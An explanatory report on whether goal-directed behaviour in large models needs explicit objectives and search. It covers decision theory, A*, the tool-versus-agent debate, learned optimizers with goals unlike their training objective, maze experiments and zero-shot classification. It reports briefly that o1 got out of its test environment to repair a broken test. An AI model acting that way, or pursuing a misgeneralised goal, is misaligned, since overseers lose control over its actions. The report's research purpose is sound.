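# Whether Goal-Directed Behaviour Requires Explicit Objectives and Search in Large Models

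## What counts as an explicit objective, and what counts as search?

Goal-directed behaviour tends to bring about a particular outcome and adjusts when circumstances change. For example, a driver who meets a closed road takes another one to the same town, whereas a stone rolling towards the town doesn't find a way around a fence that blocks it. For much of the history of artificial intelligence (AI), engineers who wanted goal-directed behaviour from a machine programmed it with an objective (a rule that scores outcomes) and a search (a procedure that generates possible courses of action, evaluates them and picks one).

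Today's large language models start out without explicit objectives or search. Their developers first train them to predict text, and nobody programs in a list of preferred outcomes or a routine for comparing plans. The models can still sort documents into categories, play games and carry out long tasks on a computer. Either they do this without objectives and search, or training has produced some version of both inside them. It is hard to tell which, partly because "objective" and "search" each have several meanings.

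### The textbook agent

The standard account of a rational agent comes from decision theory. The agent has a utility function U, which assigns to each possible state of the world a number for how desirable that state is. An action can have several possible results, so the agent weights the utility of each result by its probability. In the notation of TU Wien's *Einführung in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a set of lecture slides, the expected utility of an action a, given evidence e, is

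EU(a | e) = Σ P(Result(a) = s′ | a, e) × U(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes s′. The agent takes the action with the largest EU. There is a worked case in NTNU's *Rational decisions*, lecture slides from a Norwegian university. One action leads to outcomes worth 10, 20 and 5 with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, which comes to 10.5. Another yields 20 whatever happens. The last is an even chance of 5 or 30, which averages 17.5. The agent takes the sure 20.

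In this formula, U is the objective, and running through the actions to find the best one is a search, though a very short one. *Rational Decisions*, Russell and Song's slides for an AI course at Berkeley, gives the theorem behind the formula. If an agent's preferences meet a few constraints (one of them rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A), then some utility function exists whose maximisation describes the agent's choices. The theorem only claims that the choices can be described this way, and Russell and Song add that a rational agent need not represent utilities or probabilities at all. Their example is a lookup table for perfect tic-tac-toe, which gives a best move for every position. A player who follows the table never loses, although no entry in it represents winning.

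Such a list is a policy, meaning a rule that gives a probability for each action in each situation (in the tic-tac-toe list, every probability can be 0 or 1). Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, write a policy as π(a | x), the probability of action a given input x. This definition doesn't specify how the probabilities are produced. *Policy function approximations (PFAs)*, a reference page on decision methods, groups lookup tables and neural networks together as functions that map a state to a decision without solving an optimisation problem. That fairly describes what the programmer wrote, but it is much harder to establish what a trained network computes between its input and its output.

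### Tree search

When one action leads to further choices, comparing actions means comparing sequences of actions, which branch like a tree. For example, if a walker can turn left or right, and each turn leads to a junction with two possible endpoints, there are four routes to compare.

1. Expand: list the available moves, the positions they lead to, and the moves available from there.
2. Evaluate: score the positions where the tree stops. Say the ends beyond the left turn are worth 5 and 1, and those beyond the right turn 3 and 4.
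3. Back up: carry the scores towards the start, giving each junction the score of its best continuation. Left gets 5 and right gets 4.
4. Choose: take the move with the best backed-up score, here left.

If an opponent picks the way at the junctions, backing up takes the lower score instead, and right wins by 3 to 1.

Trees soon grow too large to expand in full, so practical programs expand the promising parts first. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, introduced a method of this kind called A* (pronounced "A star") and named navigation through a maze among the problems of this type. The program gives each position n a score

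f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g is the cost of the cheapest path found so far from the start to n, and h is an estimate of the cost still to go. It takes the open position with the smallest f. If that position is the goal, it stops; otherwise it expands the position, scores the neighbours and repeats. Each position keeps a pointer to the one before it, so the program can read the route backwards from the goal. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael proved that the route is a cheapest one provided h never exceeds the true remaining cost.

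### Next-token prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, the network receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. A loss, the number that training pushes down, then compares those probabilities with the actual text:

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The loss is the average, over the T tokens of a text, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. This negative logarithm is about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that fix what it computes) to lower the loss across a very large body of text. Researchers call the result a base model.

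To produce text, a program runs the network once (a forward pass), draws a token from the resulting probabilities, adds it to the input and repeats. So a language model is a policy too, with the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. Its loss contains no term for the text's effects, so training treats a losing chess move in the data the same as a winning one.

### Four places for an objective

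An objective can be found in the loss or, in reinforcement learning, in the reward, which is the number a system receives for its actions. Either one shapes the network during training, but Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) point out in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that the output of a finished network no longer depends on the objective that selected it.

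An objective can also be part of the program at run time, like the goal square and step costs in A*, which cannot run without them. Or it can be in the prompt, the text that a user or a program gives the model. Everitt and colleagues call an agent goal-conditional when it takes its task as part of its input. An instruction such as "reach the exit" specifies less than a utility function, because it names an outcome but gives no rule for scoring one position against another. The network has to do any scoring that occurs.

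The remaining place to look for an explicit objective is the network's own representations. Hubinger and colleagues reserve the word "optimizer" for a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Behaviour alone cannot show whether a system meets this definition, because the definition concerns the algorithm it runs. Their example of something that does not meet it is a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle because its designer optimised it to do so, not because it optimises anything itself. One can still describe the cap as pursuing the objective "behave like a bottle cap", but this description predicts nothing new.

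If training produces an optimizer, its objective may differ from the one used in training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching doors, in mazes where every door is red. In those mazes, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and a few red objects, the agent might head for the doors or for the red objects. The training objective and the learned one therefore need separate names.

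### Four places for search

Search can happen before a network runs, when its training data is produced. Someone could solve a million mazes with A*, record the moves, and train a network to reproduce them. The network would then directly give the answers that a search would have computed, which is called amortised planning. Researchers have done the same with chess engines.

Alternatively, an ordinary program can run the search while the system is in use, building the search tree itself and using the network to suggest moves or score positions. The objective and the search are then both explicit, and the network is one component of the system.

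Search inside a single forward pass is the contested case. Networks can be built to do it. Hubinger and colleagues cite TreeQN, a game-playing network designed to perform tree search over its internal states, and suggest that training might find a similar algorithm in a network without that design. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps such a search could take.

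A model that writes out its reasoning before answering (its chain of thought) can carry out more sequential steps than it can when computing a single token, because each token it writes becomes input for the next. It can write down a candidate route, detect that the route is blocked and try another.

Gradient descent is also a search, and Hubinger and colleagues count it as one, but it searches over parameter settings rather than actions. Every network trained this way is produced by that search, so counting it would make the answer to this report's question trivially yes.

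### One maze, three systems

Take a maze of nine squares, with the start S at A1, the exit E at B3 and a wall in the middle.

```
3   .   E   .
2   .   #   .
1   S   .   .
    A   B   C
```

The shortest route goes up, up, right. A* scores each square by adding the steps taken from the start to an estimate of the steps left, which ignores walls. It begins by expanding A1. The neighbours, A2 and B1, both score 3, since each is one step from the start and an estimated two from the exit. The program may well expand B1 first. The next square that way, C1, scores 5, so the program expands A2 and then A3, which each score 3, and reaches the exit at B3.

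The second system is a stored table of moves: up at A1, up at A2, right at A3. The third is a language model whose prompt contains the grid as text and an instruction to reach the exit, and a program queries it for one move at a time. All three can make the same moves, so an observer of this one run could not tell them apart.

A better test for memorised routes is to change the task while the agent is moving through the maze. Project Telos, a research project on detecting goals in AI systems, proposes adding a wall, moving the goal or displacing the agent partway through. If the agent keeps adapting, that is evidence against a memorised route.

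| System | Objective at run time | Search | New wall at A3 | Exit moved to C1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | In the program | In the program | Takes the five-step route by the right | Goes right twice |
| Stored table | None | None now; perhaps when someone filled it in | Stops at A2, pushing against the wall | Walks to B3 as before |
| Language model | In the prompt, perhaps in the network | In written reasoning, in the forward pass, or nowhere | Should take the five-step route, if it adapts | Should go right twice, if it adapts |

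*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to the third row. The researchers prompted GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model that reasons in writing, to reach a goal square on a grid, and used the A* search algorithm to work out which moves were optimal. The model chose optimal moves 97.3% of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 78.7% of the time on 15-by-15 grids. With no obstacles the figure was 100%, and in the densest mazes it was 66.6%. Swapping the start and goal, or reflecting, rotating or transposing the grid, made no statistically significant difference, whereas a fixed table of moves would have failed after these changes.

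The errors do not look like those of A* either. When Project Telos mapped the same model's choice at every square of some 9-by-9 grids, one map had two neighbouring squares pointing at each other, so that an agent following it would step back and forth for ever. A* with a correct map cannot do that. Arghal and colleagues also placed a useless key in a maze. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. Their guess is that an association from training, keys meaning progress in games, competes with the goal in the prompt. (Whether a wrong move shows a lack of ability or a lack of pursuit is a separate problem, which Everitt and colleagues tackle by comparing a model's performance with what its abilities would allow.)

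Tests that add walls or move the exit can rule out a fixed list of moves, but they cannot show that a search took place. For a small maze, a larger table could pass them. A table covering every position of the agent and the exit and every arrangement of walls needs only 9,216 entries for a nine-square maze. For a 15-by-15 maze the count has 72 digits, which is far too many cases to memorise, but a few simple rules could still handle many of them. For example, "Step towards the exit, and follow the wall when blocked" adapts to many changes without ever comparing two routes.

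Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers that read information out of a network's activations. Before the model began to reason, the probes recovered what each square contained with roughly 70 to 75% accuracy, placing the agent and the goal near their true positions but blurred. A second decoder, trained to predict the coming moves, got the next move right 66.5% of the time after the written reasoning, against 41.5% before. It got the next five moves all right at best 7.3% of the time. Blind guessing would manage 0.1%, but that is a low bar because routes across a grid tend to repeat the same move. When the researchers altered activations to shift the agent or the goal, the model's choices changed only if they altered every layer at once. The model therefore has something like a map and traces of a plan, but this does not establish search, and nobody has yet observed it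 comparing routes inside a forward pass.

### Several questions in place of one

Whether goal-directed behaviour requires objectives and search is several separate questions. Two are about training: whether the training signal must score outcomes or a prediction loss is enough, and whether someone must run a search to produce the data. Another is whether the system needs a scoring rule or a search program around the network at run time. The last is whether a network that started with neither learns an objective or a search of its own. A yes to one question does not imply a yes to another. For example, a stored table filled in using A* needed search when it was built but needs none when it is used.

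An objective or search used in training or at run time calls for different evidence from one the network has learned. An experimenter can remove a training or run-time component and measure what the system loses. A learned one has no labelled part to remove, so researchers have to find the structure and then change it to see whether behaviour changes. Finding a search would still not settle whether the network has a stable goal. Hubinger and colleagues assume that internal search brings coherent objectives with it, but they concede in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for them.

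## Why were capable systems expected to need an agent design?

Before large language models, people who debated the future of AI mostly expected a very capable system to be a textbook agent, one that takes whatever action scores highest on its objective. Some of them built this into their definition of AI. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) complained that a 2008 paper by Omohundro defined "artificial intelligence" as something with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world. That definition gives every AI goals, so it rules out asking whether a capable one could do without them.

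The people who argued for this expectation often defended different claims. The claim that a system can't be very capable unless it is an agent is much stronger than the claim that agents will perform better or that customers will prefer them, because agents could dominate the market even if other designs were also very capable.

### Tool AI

Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why it did not recommend the Singularity Institute, a group that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. His counterexample to the agent picture was Google Maps. As he understood it, the program scores several routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The user can follow the route, ignore it or change the settings. One could fit a utility function to what the program does, as one could to any set of actions, but he did not see it as trying to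 maximise any single quantity.

Karnofsky then described a tool and an agent as two-step programs with the same first step. Both calculate which action A would maximise a parameter P, given a fixed set of data D. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely consequences of A and the alternatives to it, while the agent executes A. So the tool has an explicit objective and an explicit search, and differs from the agent only in the second step.

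He argued that practically all existing software can run as a tool. He also said, without high confidence, that intelligence seems to involve considering actions and scoring them before executing any. If programmers can separate those steps from execution, they can leave execution out. He concluded that a tool version of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is possible and should be the "default picture" of how AGI will work. If the tool needed more data, it could recommend collecting some and explain why.

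In hindsight, the weak point is the assumption that scoring options is "separate" from acting on them. Karnofsky allowed that some routes to AGI might rule out a tool mode, such as a black-box emulation of a human mind. A trained network can have the same problem. A programmer can stop a language model's output from reaching the outside world, but cannot point to the lines of code where the model scores its options.

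Yudkowsky (2012) answered Karnofsky on behalf of the Singularity Institute in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. Karnofsky had described his tool as a loop that predicts the outcome of every possible action, computes its utility and reports the best action. Yudkowsky objected that no program can check all possible actions. Even a route planner needs something like A*, and a faster variant of A* gives up the guarantee of finding the best route. Harder problems need much more than a faster loop. By his account, researchers took 15 years to prove that some position of the Rubik's Cube needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. A machine that improved on such results would have to do original computer science, whether or not anyone let it act on its findings.

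He listed four components that the sketch left unexplained: something that understands what the user wants, a model of the world, a planner that finds good actions without trying them all, and something that explains the answer. An agent needs most of the same components. Explaining the answer is also hard. If a chess program recommends a pawn move and the player asks why, the true answer is a tree of billions of move sequences. A designer could add "the user should understand the plan" to the objective, but the program would then be optimising what a person believes, which is an effect on the world.

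Tools could still be possible, and Yudkowsky said that the suggestion might even be right. He claimed that a strong planner needs an objective and a search even if it only gives advice. In an older passage, which Karnofsky quotes, he made a broader claim that covers systems that only answer questions. He wrote that "the AI needs goals in order to decide how to think", since it has to choose what to learn and pick its answer from a huge space of possible responses. Karnofsky found this vague and thought ordinary software was evidence against it. A language model is a better test than the software of 2012, because it picks answers from a huge space and nobody wrote a goal into it for doing so.

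*Tools want to become agents*, a short forum post, argues that when someone asks an AI tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they have, the best plan may be to let the AI act. The AI is one of those resources, and it may be unusually good at getting things done. This argument applies to a system that already ranks plans by their results in the world, but not obviously to an image classifier or a next-token predictor.

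### Agents as better predictors

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (Gwern, 2016) argued that agent AIs would outcompete tool AIs in the market and be more intelligent.

The market argument starts from the time lost waiting for people. If a human overseer takes up a share h of the time spent on each decision, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/h times as fast. A trading program whose overseer accounts for half the delay can therefore run at most twice as fast as it does now. People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, the humans first chose most of the moves, then picked among the program's suggestions, and by about 2007 were losing games through errors as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Gwern adds that customers want to be at their destination more than they want good directions.

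Yudkowsky had made a similar point about existing software. A car changes its fuel mix without the driver's approval, and factory robots move on their own rather than advising a worker how to move. Karnofsky had also heard the argument that people would build agents to get ahead of rivals. He thought this called for security measures to stop them. The argument doesn't affect his claim that a capable tool is possible.

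The argument about intelligence applies even to tasks that do not seem to require action, such as classifying images. Gwern counts any choice a system makes about its own learning or computation as an action. Such choices include which part of an image to examine, how long to keep computing, which examples to train on, what new data to request, and what experiment to run. Most data points would barely improve a trained classifier because they lie far from any boundary it is unsure about, so a system that chooses well should learn more from less data.

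A system that chooses its own data can need far fewer labels than one given random examples. Suppose a classifier has to find the point on a line from 0 to 1 where one category changes to another. Locating that point to within 0.001 takes on the order of a thousand labelled points if they are picked at random, but ten are enough if the classifier chooses each one, because it can halve the remaining interval every time. In general, for an error of ε, choosing the points reduces the number of labels needed in toy problems like this one from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

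Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, and better wherever actions help. An agent can always act as a tool by choosing only to communicate. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless, and a long enough horizon for exploration to be worthwhile. It compares the best possible systems, so it doesn't show which design does better with fixed resources. Gwern calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch", and concedes that agents are harder to build, can need much more computation to train, and may be more or less efficient with data.

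He predicts that image classifiers will be faster at a given accuracy if they can vary how long they compute. He expects them to classify better if they have attention (a mechanism that weights some parts of the input more than others), and also if they can request particular kinds of image. He expects automated design of the network to help further.

Gwern counts attention as a kind of action, and it is now a standard part of language models, but weighting some words over others involves no preference about what happens in the world. A program outside the network usually chooses the training data or network design. A classifier could benefit from all of these choices and still have no goal of its own when someone uses it. The argument does apply to training, since it predicts that a learner with a fixed dataset will fall behind one that acts and sees the results. Gwern's example is AlphaGo,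 which learned to predict human Go moves and reached superhuman strength only after playing against itself. Human game records contain few of the positions that follow terrible moves, so a pure predictor has little data to guide its reply when an opponent plays one.

In a later remark added to the essay, Gwern discusses GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He had considered the idea that a tool might contain agent-like planning "mostly theoretical" until he saw how well a model trained only on prediction could imitate agents. If a tool can contain such planning, the line between tool and agent is less clear than Karnofsky hoped, but it is also harder to argue that agent-like behaviour requires an agent design.

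### General ability from bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) disagreed about the value of agents. He started from how companies develop AI. Research and development consists of tasks, and if AI can gradually automate all human tasks, it can automate these too. The result would be a collection of systems that can build new systems on request, which he called comprehensive AI services. The collection would be general because one of its services is developing new services, but each system in it could have a narrow job and stop when that job was done.

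Drexler's main example is translation. A translation system takes in one text, produces another, and the task ends. It might draw on superhuman knowledge of history or chemistry, but if developers optimise it for quality and efficiency, any computation spent on other ends is waste. Drexler saw little benefit in describing such a system as maximising a utility function over future states of the world.

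His scheme allows agents as products with bounded tasks. He rejected the need for a single agent with open-ended goals because he thought the services could do anything it could, "including the service of coordinating" the others. He expected services to become highly capable before such an agent existed, leaving little incentive to build one. He still thought people would probably build one unless someone actively prevented it, and he warned that services working together might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended.

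Drexler and Gwern therefore make opposite forecasts about the market, and language models partly support both. One network now translates, summarises and writes programs, which doesn't fit Drexler's picture of specialised components assembled into larger systems very well. A model that handles one request and then stops is close to what he meant by a service, but companies have still gone on to sell agents, as Gwern predicted.

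*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a recent version of the opposing case. It argues that AI companies are trying to make their models more agentic because it makes business sense, and that training a model to be more effective tends to make it more "driven" whatever the engineers intend. The page cites a test in which OpenAI's o1 model got out of its test environment to repair a broken test. That incident shows initiative on one task, but testing the broader claim that training for effectiveness also produces drive would require comparisons between models.

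### Why training might produce a search

The arguments so far are mostly about what engineers will choose to build. Hubinger and colleagues asked whether training could produce a model that runs an internal search even though no engineer chose to build one. They called such a model a mesa-optimizer (from the Greek for "below") and gave two reasons to expect one.

The first reason is generalisation. To get good behaviour, something has to select it from the many possible policies. They measured this selection in bits, where each bit cuts the remaining candidates in half. Training can do the selecting in advance, by tuning rules of thumb, or the network can do some of it at run time, by searching for a good action in the situation at hand. Suppose there are N kinds of situation, each needing a completely different policy. Training has P bits to spend, and it costs f(x) of them to produce a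 network that can do x bits of selection for itself. The rest is spread over the N situations, so each one gets

(P − f(x)) / N + x

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose P is 1,000 bits and a network that searches with x = 20 uses 600 of them. With 10 kinds of situation, training without search gives each kind 100 bits and training with search gives 40 + 20 = 60, so rules of thumb do better. With 100 kinds, rules of thumb provide 10 bits each and search provides 4 + 20 = 24. The two are equal at 30 kinds, and beyond that search's advantage grows with the number of kinds.

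Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. Its strongest assumption is that situations have nothing in common. In practice, one rule can work in very many of them, as wall-following does in mazes. The more the situations overlap, the less the training effort has to be divided among them.

Their other reason is compression, since training tends to favour simple functions. A list of every turn in a long maze is longer than a general procedure for solving mazes, so a strong enough preference for short descriptions could produce a maze-solver even if training contained only one maze. In *Does it need to be either "pure search" or "no search"?*, an online discussion of this argument, a commenter points out that the short description has to cover the whole system, not just its goal. A goal that takes little space to encode in a network may not look simple to a person.

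The paper also describes several features of training that make learned search less likely. A limit on computing time favours answers worked out in advance. Gradient descent moves by small improvements, and a partly formed search algorithm may not improve performance at all. Developers in 2019 also used far more computation to train a model than to run it, which favours doing the selection during training. Other features make search more likely. Storing intermediate results gives the network more time to search. Human data might also favour search, because a network may need something like human judgement to predict what people do, and could reuse that machinery to pursue ends of its own.

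Their clearest prediction was that a network trained to score chess moves directly "plausibly would have to learn" something like an internal tree search to play well with reasonable limits on its computation. They thought some skills, such as tic-tac-toe, don't need such a search.

### LeCun and Sutton on language models

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, still defends a design with an explicit objective and search. His position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes a system whose world model predicts the next state from the present state and an action. A separate cost module scores states. To act, the system looks for the sequence of actions that makes the total cost

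C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s_T)

as low as possible over the predicted states s₁ to s_T, and can replan as it goes. Designers fix part of the cost, and a trained critic estimates what costs will follow later. Most of the learning is self-supervised prediction, so LeCun has no quarrel with prediction as such. He thinks that human-level intelligence also needs a planner and a cost. Even so, his design includes a fast mode in which a policy acts without planning, and the planner's results can train that policy. This is amortised planning, and it allows skilled behaviour without search on tasks the system has practised.

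LeCun has also argued that errors must build up when a model writes one token after another. If each token has a probability e of making the answer wrong, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which is under 1% for e = 0.01 and n = 500. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that later tokens cannot correct them, but the second assumption fails for a model that corrects its own mistakes.

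Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, argued in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that next-token prediction is not a real goal, because predicting text does not change the world. He treated intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. In his view, a system without a goal has no right thing to do, so it cannot learn from the results of its actions. Patel answered that prediction can supply the initial knowledge, and reinforcement learning can then add a goal such as getting a mathematics problem right.

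Sutton is correct about the loss, but a network could still come out of training with goals that the loss doesn't specify, particularly when the people who wrote its training data were pursuing goals themselves.

### What would count against each argument

A single capable system without the supposedly essential part is enough to refute a claim of necessity. Claims about performance need a comparison at equal data and computation, since an agent that wins with ten times the training has not shown much. Sales can settle the market claims, but sales don't show that the losing design was incapable. (Theorems about coherent preferences offer another route to the claim of necessity, with premises of their own.)

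| Argument | What it claims | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Agents are unnecessary | Very capable systems can advise and leave the decision to people |
| Yudkowsky | Strong planning needs an objective and search, even in an adviser | Strong advisers contain much the same machinery as agents |
| Gwern | Agents perform better and sell better | Systems that choose their data and computation win even at classification |
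| Drexler | General agents are unnecessary and add little value | Bounded services reach broad ability first |
| Hubinger and colleagues | Training may favour internal search | Search appears where tasks are varied; a network strong at chess has probably learned one |
| LeCun | Human-level intelligence needs a cost and a planner | Token predictors fall short where tasks need long planning |
| Sutton | Intelligence needs a goal in the world | Prediction alone yields imitation, without learning from results |

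## How does a model trained only to predict come to classify?

Gwern argued that an agent design would improve even classification, though sorting inputs into categories seems to leave little for an agent to do. Classification is therefore a useful case for testing how well prediction works without such a design.

For a long time each classifier needed its own labelled dataset and its own loss. To sort film reviews into positive and negative, people labelled many reviews, and engineers trained a network with one output per label to lower −log p(correct label). Adding a third category, "mixed", meant labelling more reviews and retraining the network. Starting from a network that had already learned to predict text made this easier, but *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) reports that strong performance on a new task still typically took thousands to hundreds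 of thousands of labelled examples.

### Reading a label off the next word

A language model can classify without any of this if someone writes the task as text. The prompt might be "Review: The plot made no sense, but I laughed all the way through. Sentiment:". Of the model's probabilities for the next token, a program looks up only those of the candidate labels. Say " positive" gets 0.03 and " negative" gets 0.01 (the space is part of the token). The other 0.96 went to continuations that aren't on the list, so the program ignores it and divides each label's probability by their sum:

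P(positive) = 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.01) = 75%, and P(negative) = 25%

A model can learn to classify sentiment even though its training loss has no term for sentiment, because reviews on the web often come with a verdict, and identifying which verdict fits a review helps the model predict that text.

Brown and colleagues tested this approach at scale with GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, mostly from the web. They varied only the prompt, without changing the model's parameters. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and no examples, while a few-shot prompt adds as many solved examples as fit, usually 10 to 100. Multiplying the probabilities of a label's tokens penalises long labels, so for most tasks the researchers compared the average likelihood per token.

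In 2020, GPT-3, a model trained only to predict, could classify, but it scored well below the best systems trained on the tasks. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tasks, it scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task. BERT-Large, an older and much smaller network, scored 69.0 after training on the tasks' labels, and the best task-trained system scored 89.0. GPT-3 was at chance (49.4%) at deciding whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

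### Correcting for common words

The probability a model gives a label also depends on how common the word is. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, gave GPT-3 a dataset with 14 equally frequent topics, and it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". They also found that GPT-3 was biased towards labels that appeared often among the prompt's examples or near the end of the prompt. Reordering the same four examples could move a small version of GPT-3 from 54.3% to 93.4% accuracy on film reviews.

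Their correction starts by measuring the bias. They replaced the review with the string "N/A", which gives no reason to favour either label. After a prompt with one negative and one positive example, GPT-3 still gave "Positive" 61.8%. The correction divides each label's probability by the probability that it got for the empty input, and then picks the largest result. A review that scores 55% positive comes out as

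0.55 / 0.618 = 0.89 for positive, and 0.45 / 0.382 = 1.18 for negative

so the answer changes to negative. On a set of news stories with four topics, this raised the largest GPT-3 from 43.9% to 73.9% without any labelled data. For one of their sentiment prompts, simply moving the cut-off for "Positive" from 50% to 68% gave 94% accuracy. The model could already tell the reviews apart, and the errors came from where the line was.

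Dividing by the "N/A" score assumes that all labels are equally likely beforehand, which is wrong if, for example, only one message in ten is a complaint. Recent models still have the bias. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) compares models' average predictions with the true label frequencies. On one set of customer requests, the difference was at most 3.3% of the probability for every zero-shot system, but on financial sentiment it was 17 to 38%.

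### Images and captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, did the equivalent for images with a system called CLIP. It has two networks, one that turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers) and one that turns text into a vector of the same length. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million captioned images. Each training step used 32,768 image-caption pairs, and the loss fell when an image's vector was closer to its own caption's vector than to those of the other 32,767 captions, and likewise for each caption. The researchers had first trained a model to predict the caption word by word, but it learned to recognise objects far more slowly.

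To classify a photograph, a program writes a caption for each label, such as "A photo of a dog." and "A photo of a cat.", and measures the cosine similarity between each caption's vector and the image's. It multiplies the similarities by a scale, which CLIP learns in training up to a maximum of 100, and applies a softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities. If the similarities are 0.30 and 0.25 and the scale is 100, the scores are 30 and 25, and

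P(dog) = e³⁰ / (e³⁰ + e²⁵) = 1 / (1 + e⁻⁵) ≈ 99.3%

Without the scale, the same similarities would give 51%.

CLIP scored 76.2% on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, which matched the original ResNet-50, a network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled images. The best system of the time reached 88.4%. CLIP was weak at classifying satellite photographs, detecting tumours in lymph nodes and counting objects. Its accuracy also depended on the wording of the labels. ImageNet has both a bird and a machine called "crane", and a bare label can't distinguish them. Replacing bare labels with the "A photo of a" caption added 1.3 points, and averaging over 80 captions added another 3.5.

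CLIP is self-supervised only in a loose sense. Nobody labelled the images to train it, but people had written the captions, which often name what is in the picture. Radford and colleagues point out that researchers have variously called similar methods unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised.

DINO models learn from images alone, by being trained to give matching outputs for different views of the same picture. They produce similar vectors for similar things, but no vector is attached to a word. To classify images, someone has to train a small readout on labelled images, usually a single layer with one set of weights per category. Meta published an ImageNet readout only for the largest DINOv3 model, so *CanViT* (2026) trained its own for five smaller ones. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that, with trained readouts, the largest DINOv3 model averages 93.0% over 12 small image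 datasets, while SigLIP, a caption-trained model, averages 93.7%.

The difference is small, given that the model was trained without captions. CLIP also classifies with one set of weights per category, but its text network computes them from the category's name. A model can apparently learn the categories about as well through prediction from images as through training on captions. Captions add the ability to specify a category by name.

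### Label-free classification in 2025 and 2026

In September 2026 the company TypeSafe released Jev. *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (Willison, 2026) describes it as a language model that returns probabilities for a list of options instead of text. Several other companies offer similar models, and researchers call them typed decision models.

Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, took 24 language-processing papers from 2024 to 2026 and replaced each paper's own classifier with Jev. They wrote the prompts from the papers' label definitions and gave Jev no labelled examples. On 12 of 46 test sets, Jev matched or beat the published method. Where that method had learned from the paper's labels, Jev managed it on only 4 of 38. (They chose the papers by hand and included many that they expected to be hard, so the proportions would differ in another sample.)

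| Task | Options | Jev, no labels | Published method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this statement true? | 2 | 96.9 | 86.6 |
| Topic of a scientific paper | 53 | 79.0 | 70.2 |
| Does one text imply another? | 4 | 76.8 | 92.4 |
| Is this advice unsafe? | 2 | 78.4 | 96.5 |
| Relation between two named things | 352 | 54.1 | 89.1 |

(Scores are out of 100, and the measure differs from row to row.)

Jev did worst when there were hundreds of options, and when annotators had followed a rule that isn't clear from the label's name. In one dataset, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts promoting hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group. The label is correct for 150 of the test posts, but Jev applied the label's literal meaning and gave it to 85. Šuppa and Kopčan attribute Jev's poor results on 18 of the 34 test sets where it fell short to conventions of this kind. Their direct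 test gives weaker support, since adding sentences that state the conventions raised scores by only 2.5 points on average.

*Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) has a clearer example, from a database of political violence. It compares zero-shot and task-trained models by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a classifier finds most members of a class and raises few false alarms. For bombings, a zero-shot model scored 0.95 and the best task-trained model 0.96. For attacks that the coders had filed under "Unknown", zero-shot models scored 0.03 to 0.09 and task-trained models 0.61 to 0.65. The meaning of "bombing" is common knowledge, but only labelled examples show when these coders used "Unknown".

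The number of labels needed to overtake a zero-shot model varies a lot. Iqbal and colleagues found that a small network trained on the task overtook Jev, a zero-shot model, on hate speech with 100 to 250 labels. On one set of customer requests it needed 2,500 to 5,000, and on another it had no clear lead even with the full training set. Each question offered 3 to 22 options, always including the right one, which makes the task easier than choosing among all 150 kinds of request.

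We should be cautious about using these results as evidence about prediction. Public test sets may have leaked into the training data, and *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (2026) raises this concern about most of the work on these models. Jev also isn't a pure predictor. Almeida (2026) says in TypeSafe's own announcement, *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, that the company used a form of reinforcement learning to train it.

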